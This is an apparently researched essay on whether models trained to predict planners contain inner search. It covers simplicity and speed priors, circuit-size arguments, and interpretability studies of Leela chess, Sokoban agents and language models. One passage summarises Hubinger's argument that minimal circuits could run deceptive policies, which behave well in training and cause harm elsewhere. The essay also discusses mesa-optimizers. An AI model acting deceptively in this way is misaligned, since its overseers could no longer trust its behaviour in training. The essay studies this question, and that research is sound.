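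The two-part code shows why this reply is strong when the data contain human limitations. Suppose the courier looks only five steps ahead. Storing that limit takes 5 bits if it can be any number from 1 to 32, so a planner with no limit is 5 bits shorter. Now suppose she goes south at the long wall from the earlier example, where north is two steps shorter but she can't see far enough to tell. The limited planner gave south a probability of one half, so her step adds 1 bit to its total. If the unlimited planner gave south 1 percent, the same step adds 6.6 bits. The difference of 5.6 bits from this one step is more than the 5 bits needed to store the limit.

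If the courier has met only short walls, however, the two planners make the same forecasts, and the unlimited one still has the shorter description. It will overestimate her foresight when she first meets a long wall. A network could make a similar mistake for a while during training if it learns to plan before it learns the limits on how people plan.

Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore addresses models of perfectly rational agents and largely doesn't apply to models of roughly rational ones. They accept that a good predictor might need to simulate human reasoning about how to reach a goal, which they describe as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". A bounded planner can do this with a search whose description is only a few bits longer than that of an unlimited search. For a courier with many destinations, that description would still be far shorter than a lookup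 table.

Their reply is also weaker when the errors in the limits are small. A model that looks twelve steps ahead will usually correctly predict the plans of a courier who looks ten steps ahead, so it may take a lot of data to detect the error. But the error will rarely make a forecast wrong, and when it does, the predicted plan will be only slightly more farsighted than hers.

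## Which model a speed prior favors

Unlike a simplicity prior, a speed prior penalizes a model's running time as well as its length. A search usually takes more steps than looking up an answer, so some forms of time penalty favor models that don't search. The best-known speed priors, however, hardly penalize search, because their penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

### Levin's measure and two speed priors

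Leonid Levin proposed the standard way of combining length and time. If a program p is L(p) bits long and takes t(p) steps to produce the data, its cost is

```
cost(p) = L(p) + log2 t(p)
```

The Levin complexity of the data, written Kt, is the lowest total of length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of running time among programs that produce the data. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another can take 1,024 times as long and have the same total. In *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, Allender, Koucký and colleagues trace the idea to Levin's work on search algorithms in the early 1970s, though he seems not to have published the definition until 1984.

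Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), which is about what kind of computable universe we should expect to live in. He described it with a random procedure called GUESS:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, set a time budget of 2^i steps.
2. Start running a program whose bits are still undecided. Each time the program needs another bit, toss a coin to choose it and halve the remaining budget.
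3. Stop when the budget runs out.

The prior probability of a string is roughly the chance that GUESS prints it. A budget twice as large is half as likely, so a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. Each bit of length reduces the weight by a factor of four, because the coin has to choose the right bit and the budget also halves. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, confirm this weight up to a constant factor and propose a variant that matches Levin's cost exactly:

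```
Schmidhuber:               weight(p) ≈ 2^(−2·L(p)) / t(p)
Filan, Hutter and Leike:   weight(p) = 2^(−L(p)) / t(p)
```

Under both priors, the probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it. Schmidhuber's original prior penalizes time less, relative to length, than the later variant does. To get the same weight as a program one bit shorter, a program has to run four times as fast under Schmidhuber's prior, but only twice as fast under the variant.

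Filan and colleagues also proved that their variant predicts well. If a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the data, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data. The bound also grows with the logarithm of the program's running time, so doubling the running time adds only about 1.4 errors to the bound. Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for such data, but for random data, Filan and colleagues could prove a useful bound only for their own variant.

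Neither prior is practical for prediction. Filan and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time program can compute either of them, even approximately. If one could, a second polynomial-time program could use it to print, at each point, whichever bit the prior gave the lower probability. Because a polynomial-time program generates this sequence, the prior would have to predict it correctly after a few errors. But the prior would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

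### A slower search loses log2 k bits, once

Suppose a search and a lookup table make the same forecasts. The table takes t steps per forecast and the search takes k times as many. After n forecasts, their costs are

```
cost(search) = L(search) + log2(k·n·t) = L(search) + log2 k + log2(n·t)
cost(table)  = L(table)  + log2(n·t)
```

The term log2(n·t) is the same for both models, so the search's speed penalty is larger by log2 k bits, regardless of how many forecasts it makes. Schmidhuber's prior counts the two lengths double, but the difference in speed penalty is still log2 k.

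The path searcher can find the courier's next step with the dynamic program described earlier, which checks up to four neighbors of each of 400 cells, or about 1,600 steps per forecast. Looking up an answer takes at least one step, so k is at most about 1,600, and the search loses at most about 10.6 bits.

For 400 destinations, the search takes 4,458 bits to describe and the table takes 320,000, so a loss of 10.6 bits makes no practical difference. It also doesn't change which model the prior favors when there are fewer destinations. The search needed about 9,300 observed steps to make up for its extra length over the uncorrected compass rule, and the time penalty adds only about 110 more.

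The table may even be slower at first. In the machine model that Filan and colleagues use, a program needs at least one step to read each of its bits. Reading the whole table takes 320,000 steps, and in that time the path searcher could make nearly 200 forecasts.

A logarithmic penalty is so weak that even an impossibly slow search would score better than the table. The search program could list every possible route and measure each one. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so it has at most 399 steps, and after the first step the courier has at most three ways to continue. That leaves fewer than 2^634 routes to check. Measuring them all might take 10^193 computing steps, which no computer could ever finish, but the penalty would be less than 650 bits. The program's total would still be over 300,000 bits lower than the table's.

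The time penalty does matter when the choice is between two searches. The dynamic program's penalty is more than 600 bits smaller than that of the program that lists every route, so the prior favors it unless its instructions are more than 600 bits longer. A logarithmic speed prior therefore favors an efficient search over a wasteful one, but it rarely favors a large table over a short search.

The result depends on taking the logarithm of the total time. If the prior instead summed the logarithms of the times for each forecast, every forecast would add 10.6 bits more to the search's penalty than to the table's. The prior would then favor the table after about 30,000 forecasts.

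Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Frontier Search*, argue that the right trade-off depends on the purpose. For a program that will run often, they suggest reducing the importance of length:

```
cost(p) = L(p)^(1/s) + log2 t(p),   with s greater than 1
```

With s = 2, the penalty for a single forecast is about 77 for the courier's search and about 566 for the table, so the formula still favors the search by a wide margin. With s = 5, the penalties are about 16.0 and 12.6, so it favors the table. Even a formula designed to favor fast programs may therefore favor the search unless its designers set s fairly high.

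### A fixed price for every step

A stronger penalty adds a fixed number of bits for every step of computation. At one bit per step, the costs after n forecasts are

```
cost(search) = 4,458 + 1,600·n
cost(table)  = 320,000 + n
```

The speed prior favors the search for the first 197 forecasts and the table after that. A smaller penalty per step delays the change. At a thousandth of a bit per step, for example, the prior starts to favor the table after about 197,000 forecasts. However small the penalty, the prior will eventually favor a table over a search that makes the same forecasts but repeats its work for each one.

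The compass rule is another alternative to the table, and it is faster than the search. Corrected with 20 exceptions for each destination, it takes about 88,700 bits. If it needs 10 steps per forecast, a speed prior favors it over the search after about 53 forecasts, and favors the table over it only after about 26,000. For a moderate number of forecasts, the prior therefore favors a heuristic policy model that is longer than the search and slower than the table.

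A program with a memory can also search once and keep the answers. Filling in the whole table takes one run of the dynamic program per destination, or 640,000 steps. At one bit per step, this program has a higher total penalty than one that stores the table from the start. Below about half a bit per step, its total penalty is lower and stays lower, because both programs just look up the answers afterwards. In that case, penalizing time reduces how often the program searches, but the program with the lowest penalty still contains a search.

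Chess endgame tables, which record the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, show the same trade-off on a much larger scale. The largest take up many terabytes, while a program that generates them by working backward from checkmate can fit in kilobytes. If generating a table takes 10^18 steps, a logarithmic penalty would add only about 60 bits for a program that regenerated the whole table for every forecast, so the prior would strongly favor that program over the stored table.

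If a speed prior applies a fixed penalty to each computation step, storing an answer lowers the total penalty when the steps saved over all its uses carry a larger penalty than the bits needed to store it. The program with the lowest penalty for predicting strong chess players would probably store tables for common endgames and work out rare ones when they arise, so it would search in only some positions.

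The time penalty can also apply to a single forecast instead of the total. Allender and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, called KT, which adds a program's length to a limit on the number of steps the program takes to answer any one question about the data. The courier's search has a KT of 6,058 bits, and the table has a KT of about 320,001. The search has the lower KT however many forecasts it makes, because repeating it adds nothing to the measure.

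### When a weak time penalty favors an inner search

Paul Christiano has analyzed how a penalty on time affects whether the best program contains a search. He considers a property that is easy to describe and check, even though any program with that property is long. Planning problems are often like this, because the requirement that a route reach the destination in as few steps as possible is short to state, but the route itself may be long.

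Suppose that n bits of the answer are unknown. A program can store them, which adds n bits to its length, or it can try all 2^n possibilities. The search takes about 2^n steps, and because the time penalty is logarithmic, this adds n bits to the penalty. Ignoring the length of the search instructions and the time to check each possibility, trying possibilities at random or in order therefore has no advantage over storing the bits under Levin's measure.

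This holds for a single problem, but the log2 k result changes the comparison when a predictor has to solve many problems with the same search. Suppose there are 400 problems, each with a 40-bit answer. Storing all the answers takes 16,000 bits. Searching for them by brute force takes 400 × 2^40 steps in total, for a penalty of 48.6 bits. Even brute force then has a far smaller penalty than storage, as it did for the courier.

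A speed prior favors a search that does better than brute force over a stored solution, even when there is only one problem to solve. In Christiano's example, a local search can fill in a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps. Its time penalty is 500 bits, half the penalty for storing the program. If the search adds only half a bit of time penalty for each bit it finds, doubling a candidate's running time adds as much to the total penalty as making the candidate two bits longer. The inner search therefore penalizes time twice as heavily, relative to length, as the prior that selected it.

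Christiano also asks what happens if the prior penalizes time less than Levin's measure does. Suppose the penalty grows by one bit each time the running time quadruples, instead of each time it doubles. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2^2000 steps then has a total penalty of 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000 bits. According to Sun and colleagues, Levin's search algorithm takes about 2^L · t steps to find a program of length L that runs for t steps. Here that is 2^3000 steps, for a penalty of 3,000/2 = 1,500 bits. The weaker penalty therefore favors running Levin's algorithm, which itself penalizes time more heavily, over storing the program.

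Christiano concludes that the speed prior has about the weakest time penalty that makes sense in such cases. With a weaker penalty, the favored program is an inner search that applies a stronger penalty itself. He also stresses how mild the speed prior is, since it treats 100 extra bits of program length as equivalent to running 2^100 times longer.

One reply to this analysis is that an inner search has to run its candidates, so each candidate must be much faster than the whole search. Designers could run the inner search themselves and use the program it finds directly. Christiano similarly hopes that the outer training process can directly learn whatever an inner search would find. For a predictor of a planner, this would be a form of amortized optimization. It works when one program can make all later forecasts, but it doesn't help much if every new situation needs a different plan.

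### Whether the smallest circuit would search

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates. Each gate operates once per input, so the number of gates measures both the circuit's size and the work it does. Allender and colleagues explain that circuit size and KT are each at most roughly a fixed power of the other. Choosing the smallest circuit is therefore similar to penalizing both a program's length and the time it takes to make one forecast.

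In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalizing a model's length favors inner optimizers and penalizing its running time disfavors them. A time penalty favors working out useful heuristics during training, they argued, instead of leaving that work to the trained model. They also speculated that a circuit with the fewest gates, or with the shortest path from input to output, can never be an inner optimizer.

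Evan Hubinger argued later that year, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that small circuits may still learn internally. He was mainly interested in deception, where a model behaves well in training but causes harm in other situations. Some had hoped that a time penalty would prevent this, because a deceptive model has to spend extra time working out whether it is still in training. His argument has the following steps:

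1. For some sets of tasks, the fastest method is to learn a good policy and then run it. An example is a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data", with different training data each time.
2. If one circuit has to handle the whole set, the smallest circuit will therefore contain a learning procedure, which searches for a policy.
3. The fastest way to find a policy need not find the fastest policy. It may find a simple one instead.
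4. If simple policies are sometimes deceptive, the smallest circuit will sometimes run a deceptive policy.

The proof in the post joins the tasks into one large task. The smallest circuit for the set is then also the smallest circuit for the joined task, so any deceptive behavior on one of the original tasks carries over. A commenter pointed out that this proof uses no facts about deception and doesn't require the circuit to search. The case for an inner search therefore depends on the first step, the claim that learning is sometimes the fastest method.

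Rohin Shah objected to that step. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a program that does it directly, though such a program would be faster. The argument for removing unnecessary thoughts about deception is also an argument for removing the search and storing its result in the circuit. With several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and then run the best policy for it, stored in advance. In a predictable environment, it might need only the best sequence of actions, not a complete policy.

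Hubinger replied that a giant lookup table would be fast but too large to be the smallest circuit. He also thought that, with enough tasks, a table would not be the fastest option either. His example was finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill. The post itself says that a table will probably be best for a few tasks, but that it grows with every task while a learning procedure stays the same size.

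Shah accepted that the smallest circuit and the fastest program can differ, and that a lookup table can't cover infinitely many inputs. He still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought a general search for whatever scores best on a fixed objective is very inefficient when the inputs have any reasonable structure.

The courier example supports each of them under different conditions. If the map never changes, someone can work out every step in advance, and the fastest predictor is a table, as Shah's argument implies. If the predictor has to work on any map, the table needs a separate set of answers for each one. Each of the grid's 760 borders may or may not have a wall, so there are up to 2^760 maps. No physical table could hold that many answers, and no penalty on computation time would be large enough to favor one. Local heuristics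 will not give perfect forecasts either, because the right step can depend on a wall far away.

That still doesn't prove that the smallest circuit for all maps would compare routes, because an undiscovered formula might give the answer without a search, as the exclusive-or rule does for Nim. But a short general search is the best method anyone could readily write down. Predicting a planner in unfamiliar surroundings is therefore closer to Hubinger's case, while predicting someone's routine on a known map is closer to Shah's.

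The third step of Hubinger's argument matters for predictors even without deception. A penalty on the whole program's running time doesn't automatically apply to the models the program considers as it runs. A predictor that works out a new agent's policy from a few observations could quickly find a short program that contains a planner. Designers who control the inner search can address this. ROTE, for example, favors code that runs quickly.

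A time penalty could also backfire, according to Hubinger and colleagues, if the right objective takes a lot of computation to represent. The penalty may then favor a search with an objective that takes less computation and gave the same results in training. Suppose the courier avoids crowded streets to save time. A predictor that only counts cells would take less computation and be right on quiet days, but on a busy day it would predict a route she wouldn't take.

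### Which penalty a neural network resembles

Another option is to cap the steps per forecast and impose no time penalty below the cap. If the courier's search does one operation at a time, a cap under 1,600 steps excludes it and a higher cap allows it without penalty. The table below compares the kinds of penalty for 400 destinations and 100,000 forecasts, assuming that the search takes 1,600 steps per forecast, the corrected compass rule takes 10, and the lookup table takes one.

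| Time penalty | Search | Corrected compass rule | Lookup table | Favored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,458 bits | 88,708 bits | 320,000 bits | Search |
| Log2 of total time | 4,485 bits | 88,728 bits | 320,017 bits | Search |
| One bit per step, for the slowest forecast only | 6,058 bits | 88,718 bits | 320,001 bits | Search |
| One bit per step, for all forecasts | 160,004,458 bits | 1,088,708 bits | 420,000 bits | Lookup table |
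| Cap of 1,000 steps per forecast | Excluded | 88,708 bits | 320,000 bits | Corrected compass rule |

A network with a fixed number of layers resembles the cap because it does about the same amount of computation on each pass over an input of a given length, whatever its weights compute. Training can only find computations that fit within those layers, and it saves no time by finding one that needs fewer steps. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) similarly relates Bayesian learning on neural networks to a version of Solomonoff induction with limited computation.

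Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) used the fixed-budget comparison to challenge the compression argument for inner search. Vendrov pictured a network as a parallel computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would use computation that the network could otherwise use for a better policy. Vendrov doubted that training favors short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this, and expected it to produce something more like a loose collection of heuristics.

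Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. If there are no shortcuts to learn, a search wastes little or no computation, and a preference for simplicity could favor it. The courier on an unfamiliar map with random walls fits this exception. Most human behavior is far more regular than a random maze, so his argument suggests that a network would predict much of it without searching.

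Some of the disagreement in the comments was about the meaning of "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, which is close to the definition used here. John Wentworth meant any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. He pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and little comparing complete solutions. A network could well learn to solve problems this way without searching in Vendrov's sense.

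Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) studied how tight the cap is in real networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measuring how many operations must happen one after another. They break a network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and find the longest chain. Adding up 400 numbers, for example, takes a chain of nine additions, because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time. For Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length, they calculated upper bounds on this chain ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

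These bounds are well above 1,600, but a parallel network would not need 1,600 serial steps for the courier. It could start with the distances between neighboring cells and repeatedly double the length of the routes it considers. At each doubling, it tries every cell as the halfway point between every pair of cells and keeps the shortest combination. Each doubling takes one level of additions and nine levels of comparisons. Nine doublings cover every shortest route, so the total depth is about 90.

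The drawback is the width of the computation. Each doubling needs 64 million additions, compared with 1,600 steps for the whole serial search. A network might have enough layers for this method but not enough capacity in each layer. Even if the method fits, training may not produce it. The cap therefore mainly excludes long searches in which each step depends on the previous step's result, rather than search in general.

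The theorem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis implies that planning with uncertain outcomes probably includes problems of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

Language models can get around the limit by writing out their reasoning, since each word they write starts another pass. The depth of a single pass stays about the same, but the total depth grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network can also do longer computations without writing out the steps, because it carries its internal state from one piece of text to the next. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ability to store intermediate results makes inner optimizers more likely.

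A model that reasons in text before making a forecast can run a much longer search than one that answers immediately. If its developers penalize each additional word during training, each step of the search adds a roughly fixed penalty. That penalty would favor learning common answers in advance and saving long searches for the cases that need them.

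## What trained networks do when they predict planners

A prior or a time penalty can make an internal search more or less likely, but neither is enough to establish what a particular network does. Researchers have therefore looked inside several networks that play chess and puzzle games, and found signs of planning. How far these findings apply to predictors depends on the training signal. The most detailed evidence comes from networks trained by reward, which have to reach a goal rather than match another agent's actions, as a predictor must.

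### Telling a search from a good heuristic

The path searcher and the lookup table make the same forecasts, so accuracy can't distinguish them. A researcher who could see inside the predictor would look for the parts of a search: several candidate routes, a score for each, and a comparison that picks one. If she then worsened the northern route's score and the forecast switched to the southern route, the comparison would be producing the forecast. If the forecast stayed the same, the stored routes might be a by-product.

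Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Researchers use probes to look for plans inside a network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Success in new situations and improvement with extra computing time are also some evidence of planning, but a network that repeatedly applies a heuristic could show both.

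### A chess network trained to predict a search

Leela normally plays chess by running a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that the network's policy learns to match the share of visits the search gave each move. The policy therefore predicts a planner, and it does so in a single pass without running the search program. The network is also trained to predict who wins.

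Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the searches of an earlier Leela network. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, so simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough. Each puzzle has one best line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

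They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that mattered to Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

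Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a probability falling from 50 percent to below 18 percent. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

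These tests followed only one line of play, so Jenner and colleagues claimed to have found only look-ahead, not search, which would require comparing lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for a comparison in 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves about equal probability. When Cruz interfered with the square where one option's third move would land, the probability of the other option often rose, as it should if the network compares the two lines.

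Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. But the components involved respond to particular patterns, such as an opponent's reply on the square the player has just moved to, and some matter mainly in positions that lead to checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Neither study found a score for each line of play, the part of a search that would best settle that question.

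### Look-ahead that doesn't reach the forecast

Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Under the same selection rules, the network solved 23,601 puzzles, so these failures are common.

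The look-ahead still worked in the failed puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, against 90 percent in the solved ones, and interfering with the third move's square still lowered the odds of the correct first move. But 87 percent of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network's final choice was usually a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed.

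When run on these puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average, so the network had mispredicted the search. The late layers still help in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. A preference for safe moves is usually right, but the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

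A predictor can contain a working look-ahead and still make a forecast that contradicts it, so finding the look-ahead isn't enough to show that the forecasts come from it.

### Planning in networks trained by reward

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Like Bylander's planning problem, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

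Most of these studies use a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It gets a reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search program. The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them with three layers, which run three times before every move. It carries these numbers over to the next move.

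Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route. They changed the last layer's activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and point the agent toward the long one. The agent took the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent after random changes of similar size. A similar intervention on the boxes' routes worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random changes.

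Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan in such a network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. A later study, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds it:

1. Near each box and target, the network marks possible pushes, using separate grids of numbers for each direction.
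2. Each update extends the marks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.
4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network's solve rate fell by 57.6 percent when the researchers erased what these grids had stored from earlier moves, and by 10.5 percent when they erased the other grids. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the grids for "down" and "right", so the network does choose between routes through suppression.

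Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They repeat the claim in their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

The network generates alternative routes and keeps the strongest, so it comes close to the definition of search used here. It tends to keep short routes because their two ends meet sooner, but it doesn't compute the length of any route or record it in the route's strength. It is therefore debatable whether the network scores plans on an objective that it explicitly represents.

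### From acting to predicting

The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can build a planner in a network with about 1.3 million parameters. Training could plausibly build one inside a predictor too, but the results don't show how often that would happen. A network trained by reward can try out its own plans, and any plan that finishes the level earns the reward. A predictor has to match the plan the agent actually chose, so a good plan can still be a wrong forecast. A predictor also gets the agent's actions as examples, which makes shortcuts easier to learn. Leela's policy is better evidence about predictors because it learned to match a search, although that search looked for winning moves and had none of a person's habits.

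Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks to predict the actions of Sokoban agents. Each network received the board and the agent's current action and predicted the next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents was MuZero, which runs a tree search on a learned model of the game. After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the network's predictions for MuZero were correct 40 percent of the time, equivalent to about 83 percent per action if the errors were independent. When the network also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, its accuracy rose to 87 percent.

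The predictor therefore missed most of what the search had found. It may have needed more training, since the agents had trained on 25 million steps. The researchers didn't look for planning inside the predictors, so the 40 percent could come from a short internal search or from heuristics alone.

Chung and colleagues also ran a copy of the DRC agent for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the predictor the result. This produced better forecasts than MuZero's plans did. It also puts an optimizer in the predictor, because a copy of the agent does whatever planning the agent does. The method needs access to the agent's program, which nobody has for a person. When the researchers made the model of the game less accurate, action forecasts based on simulation generally worsened more than those based on an agent's plans.

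### Building a search into the model

In *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025) built a search procedure into the network by hand. Their Differentiable Tree Search Network learns to predict what state an action leads to, what reward it brings, and how good the resulting state is. A fixed procedure uses these predictions to grow a tree of possible futures, mostly extending the branches that look best. It then works back through the tree with the Bellman equation to score the actions available now. Training adjusts all the learned parts together so that the scores fit the demonstrations.

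One test closely resembles the courier's problem. A robot on a 20 by 20 grid starts inside a walled hall and has to reach a destination outside. The networks learned from 1,000 optimal demonstrations in halls with two exits. The test halls had only one exit, so the way out could be much longer.

| Method | Reached the destination, two exits | Reached the destination, one exit |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a search | 94.5% | 47.1% |
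| Search two steps deep | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Search with separately trained parts | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Differentiable Tree Search Network | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The closed exit is like the locked door in the gem world, and it favors planning as strongly as one would expect. The network without search had learned something that usually worked in familiar halls but failed in about half of the new ones. Looking two steps ahead hardly helped, presumably because the detour was longer than two steps.

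The demonstrations included the reward for each step and the total reward that followed, which records of human behavior usually lack. The test measured whether the robot arrived, not whether it took the same steps as the demonstrator.

Mittal and colleagues also trained networks on plain written solutions to the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The search network, built on a language model and given the rules of arithmetic, solved 45 percent of new problems after training on 10,000 solutions. An ordinary language model trained on the same solutions solved 21 percent. It could also search at test time, but it did worse because its probabilities were often a poor guide to which positions were promising.

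### Predicting an agent that is learning

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the learning histories of agents trained by reward on many separate tasks, from early mistakes to later success. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it.

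A network trained to predict a learner's successive attempts at a task was then given control of a new task, and it got better from one episode to the next even though its weights stayed fixed. Networks trained only on the behavior of agents that had finished learning did not improve in this way. To predict how a learner's next attempt will differ from its last, a network has to pick up something about how the learner improves, and this network could then use that to improve its own performance.

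The trained network needed less experience to improve than the original learning algorithm did. This makes it a worse predictor of that algorithm, since an exact model would improve just as slowly. Krueger similarly worried that a model might plan better than the person it imitates.

The experiment shows what the network can do but not how. The network might try out actions and compare their results, or it might identify the kind of task and then use a policy learned in training. Laskin and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training a network to predict a learner can produce a network that learns, but weaker evidence that it produces one that searches.

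### Language models forecasting people

Language models learn to predict text, much of which describes people pursuing goals. It is harder to tell whether these models work out those people's plans than it is with networks trained on board games, partly because text has no board on which researchers can look for a plan.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared language models' predictions with a large set of human decisions. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 predicted more rational choices than people made. Their predictions were closer to expected value theory, which assumes people choose the option with the highest average payoff. A predictor that works out the best option and predicts that people will choose it would make this mistake. But people also tend to assume that others are rational, so a model could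 have learned the mistake from human writing. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and newer models may behave differently.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports how well probes could decode the upcoming actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from its activations while it acted as an agent. The best accuracy was 66 percent for the next action, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and 7.3 percent for all of the next five actions, compared with 0.1 percent. The activations therefore contain a rough plan, but it is much harder to read more than a few steps ahead. The probes decoded the model's own plan rather than one it attributed to another agent.

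In a closer case, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations represented possible rhyme words before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these representations, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. People who write verse often plan this way, so the model may have learned to do it by predicting their text. However, choosing a rhyme a few words ahead takes very little search.

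Other researchers leave the planning to a separate program. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads a description of a situation and fills in the details of a rational-agent model, such as the person's possible goals and the costs of actions. This makes the model of goals and rationality explicit, but it doesn't show how a language model predicts people without a separate planner.

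None of these studies changed the goal that a language model's activations encode for a character and then checked whether the model predicts an efficient plan for the new goal. This would be a more direct test, provided the setting was unusual enough that the model could not have memorized the plan.

### Whether training selects for a search

The chess and Sokoban networks both learned to look ahead, although nobody had built look-ahead into them. These findings rule out the strongest version of Vendrov's claim, which would be that training never produces anything like inner search.

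The findings are consistent with the weaker claim that a network's limited computation usually has better uses than general search. Leela's look-ahead covers few lines and shares the network with heuristics that can override it. Sokoban levels vary widely and mistakes in them have severe consequences, so they resemble the random mazes for which Vendrov made an exception. A general search would have worked in the hall with one exit, but ordinary training on 1,000 demonstrations did not produce such a search.

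The answer also depends on how many possibilities a system must compare to count as searching. Vendrov would not call a person's problem-solving very search-like, because the person might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth counts any general method for solving problems as search.

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* turns this into a claim about internal structure. It defines a search process as a part of a system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals, returns a plan, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest of the system. Wentworth hoped to prove that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a search process and a model of the world, but the post offers no proof. One commenter described an agent that mixes modeling and planning so thoroughly that its memory would never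 hold a separate model of the world, though it would generally need more computation.

The networks only partly meet Wentworth's standard. Leela's goal is always to win at chess. The Sokoban network handles new arrangements of targets, and Bush and colleagues found that it could still plan with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during a level. These goals and environments are new, but they are all within the same game.

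A general search would be more useful to a network that predicts many different people, because their goals differ. Networks trained on varied goals in unfamiliar settings are therefore the most likely to contain one. Leela has a single goal, so it is weak evidence about what those networks do.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Leela's 15 layers can process several lines of play in parallel, but they can't reproduce a long tree search step by step, because each line in such a search depends on the results of earlier ones.

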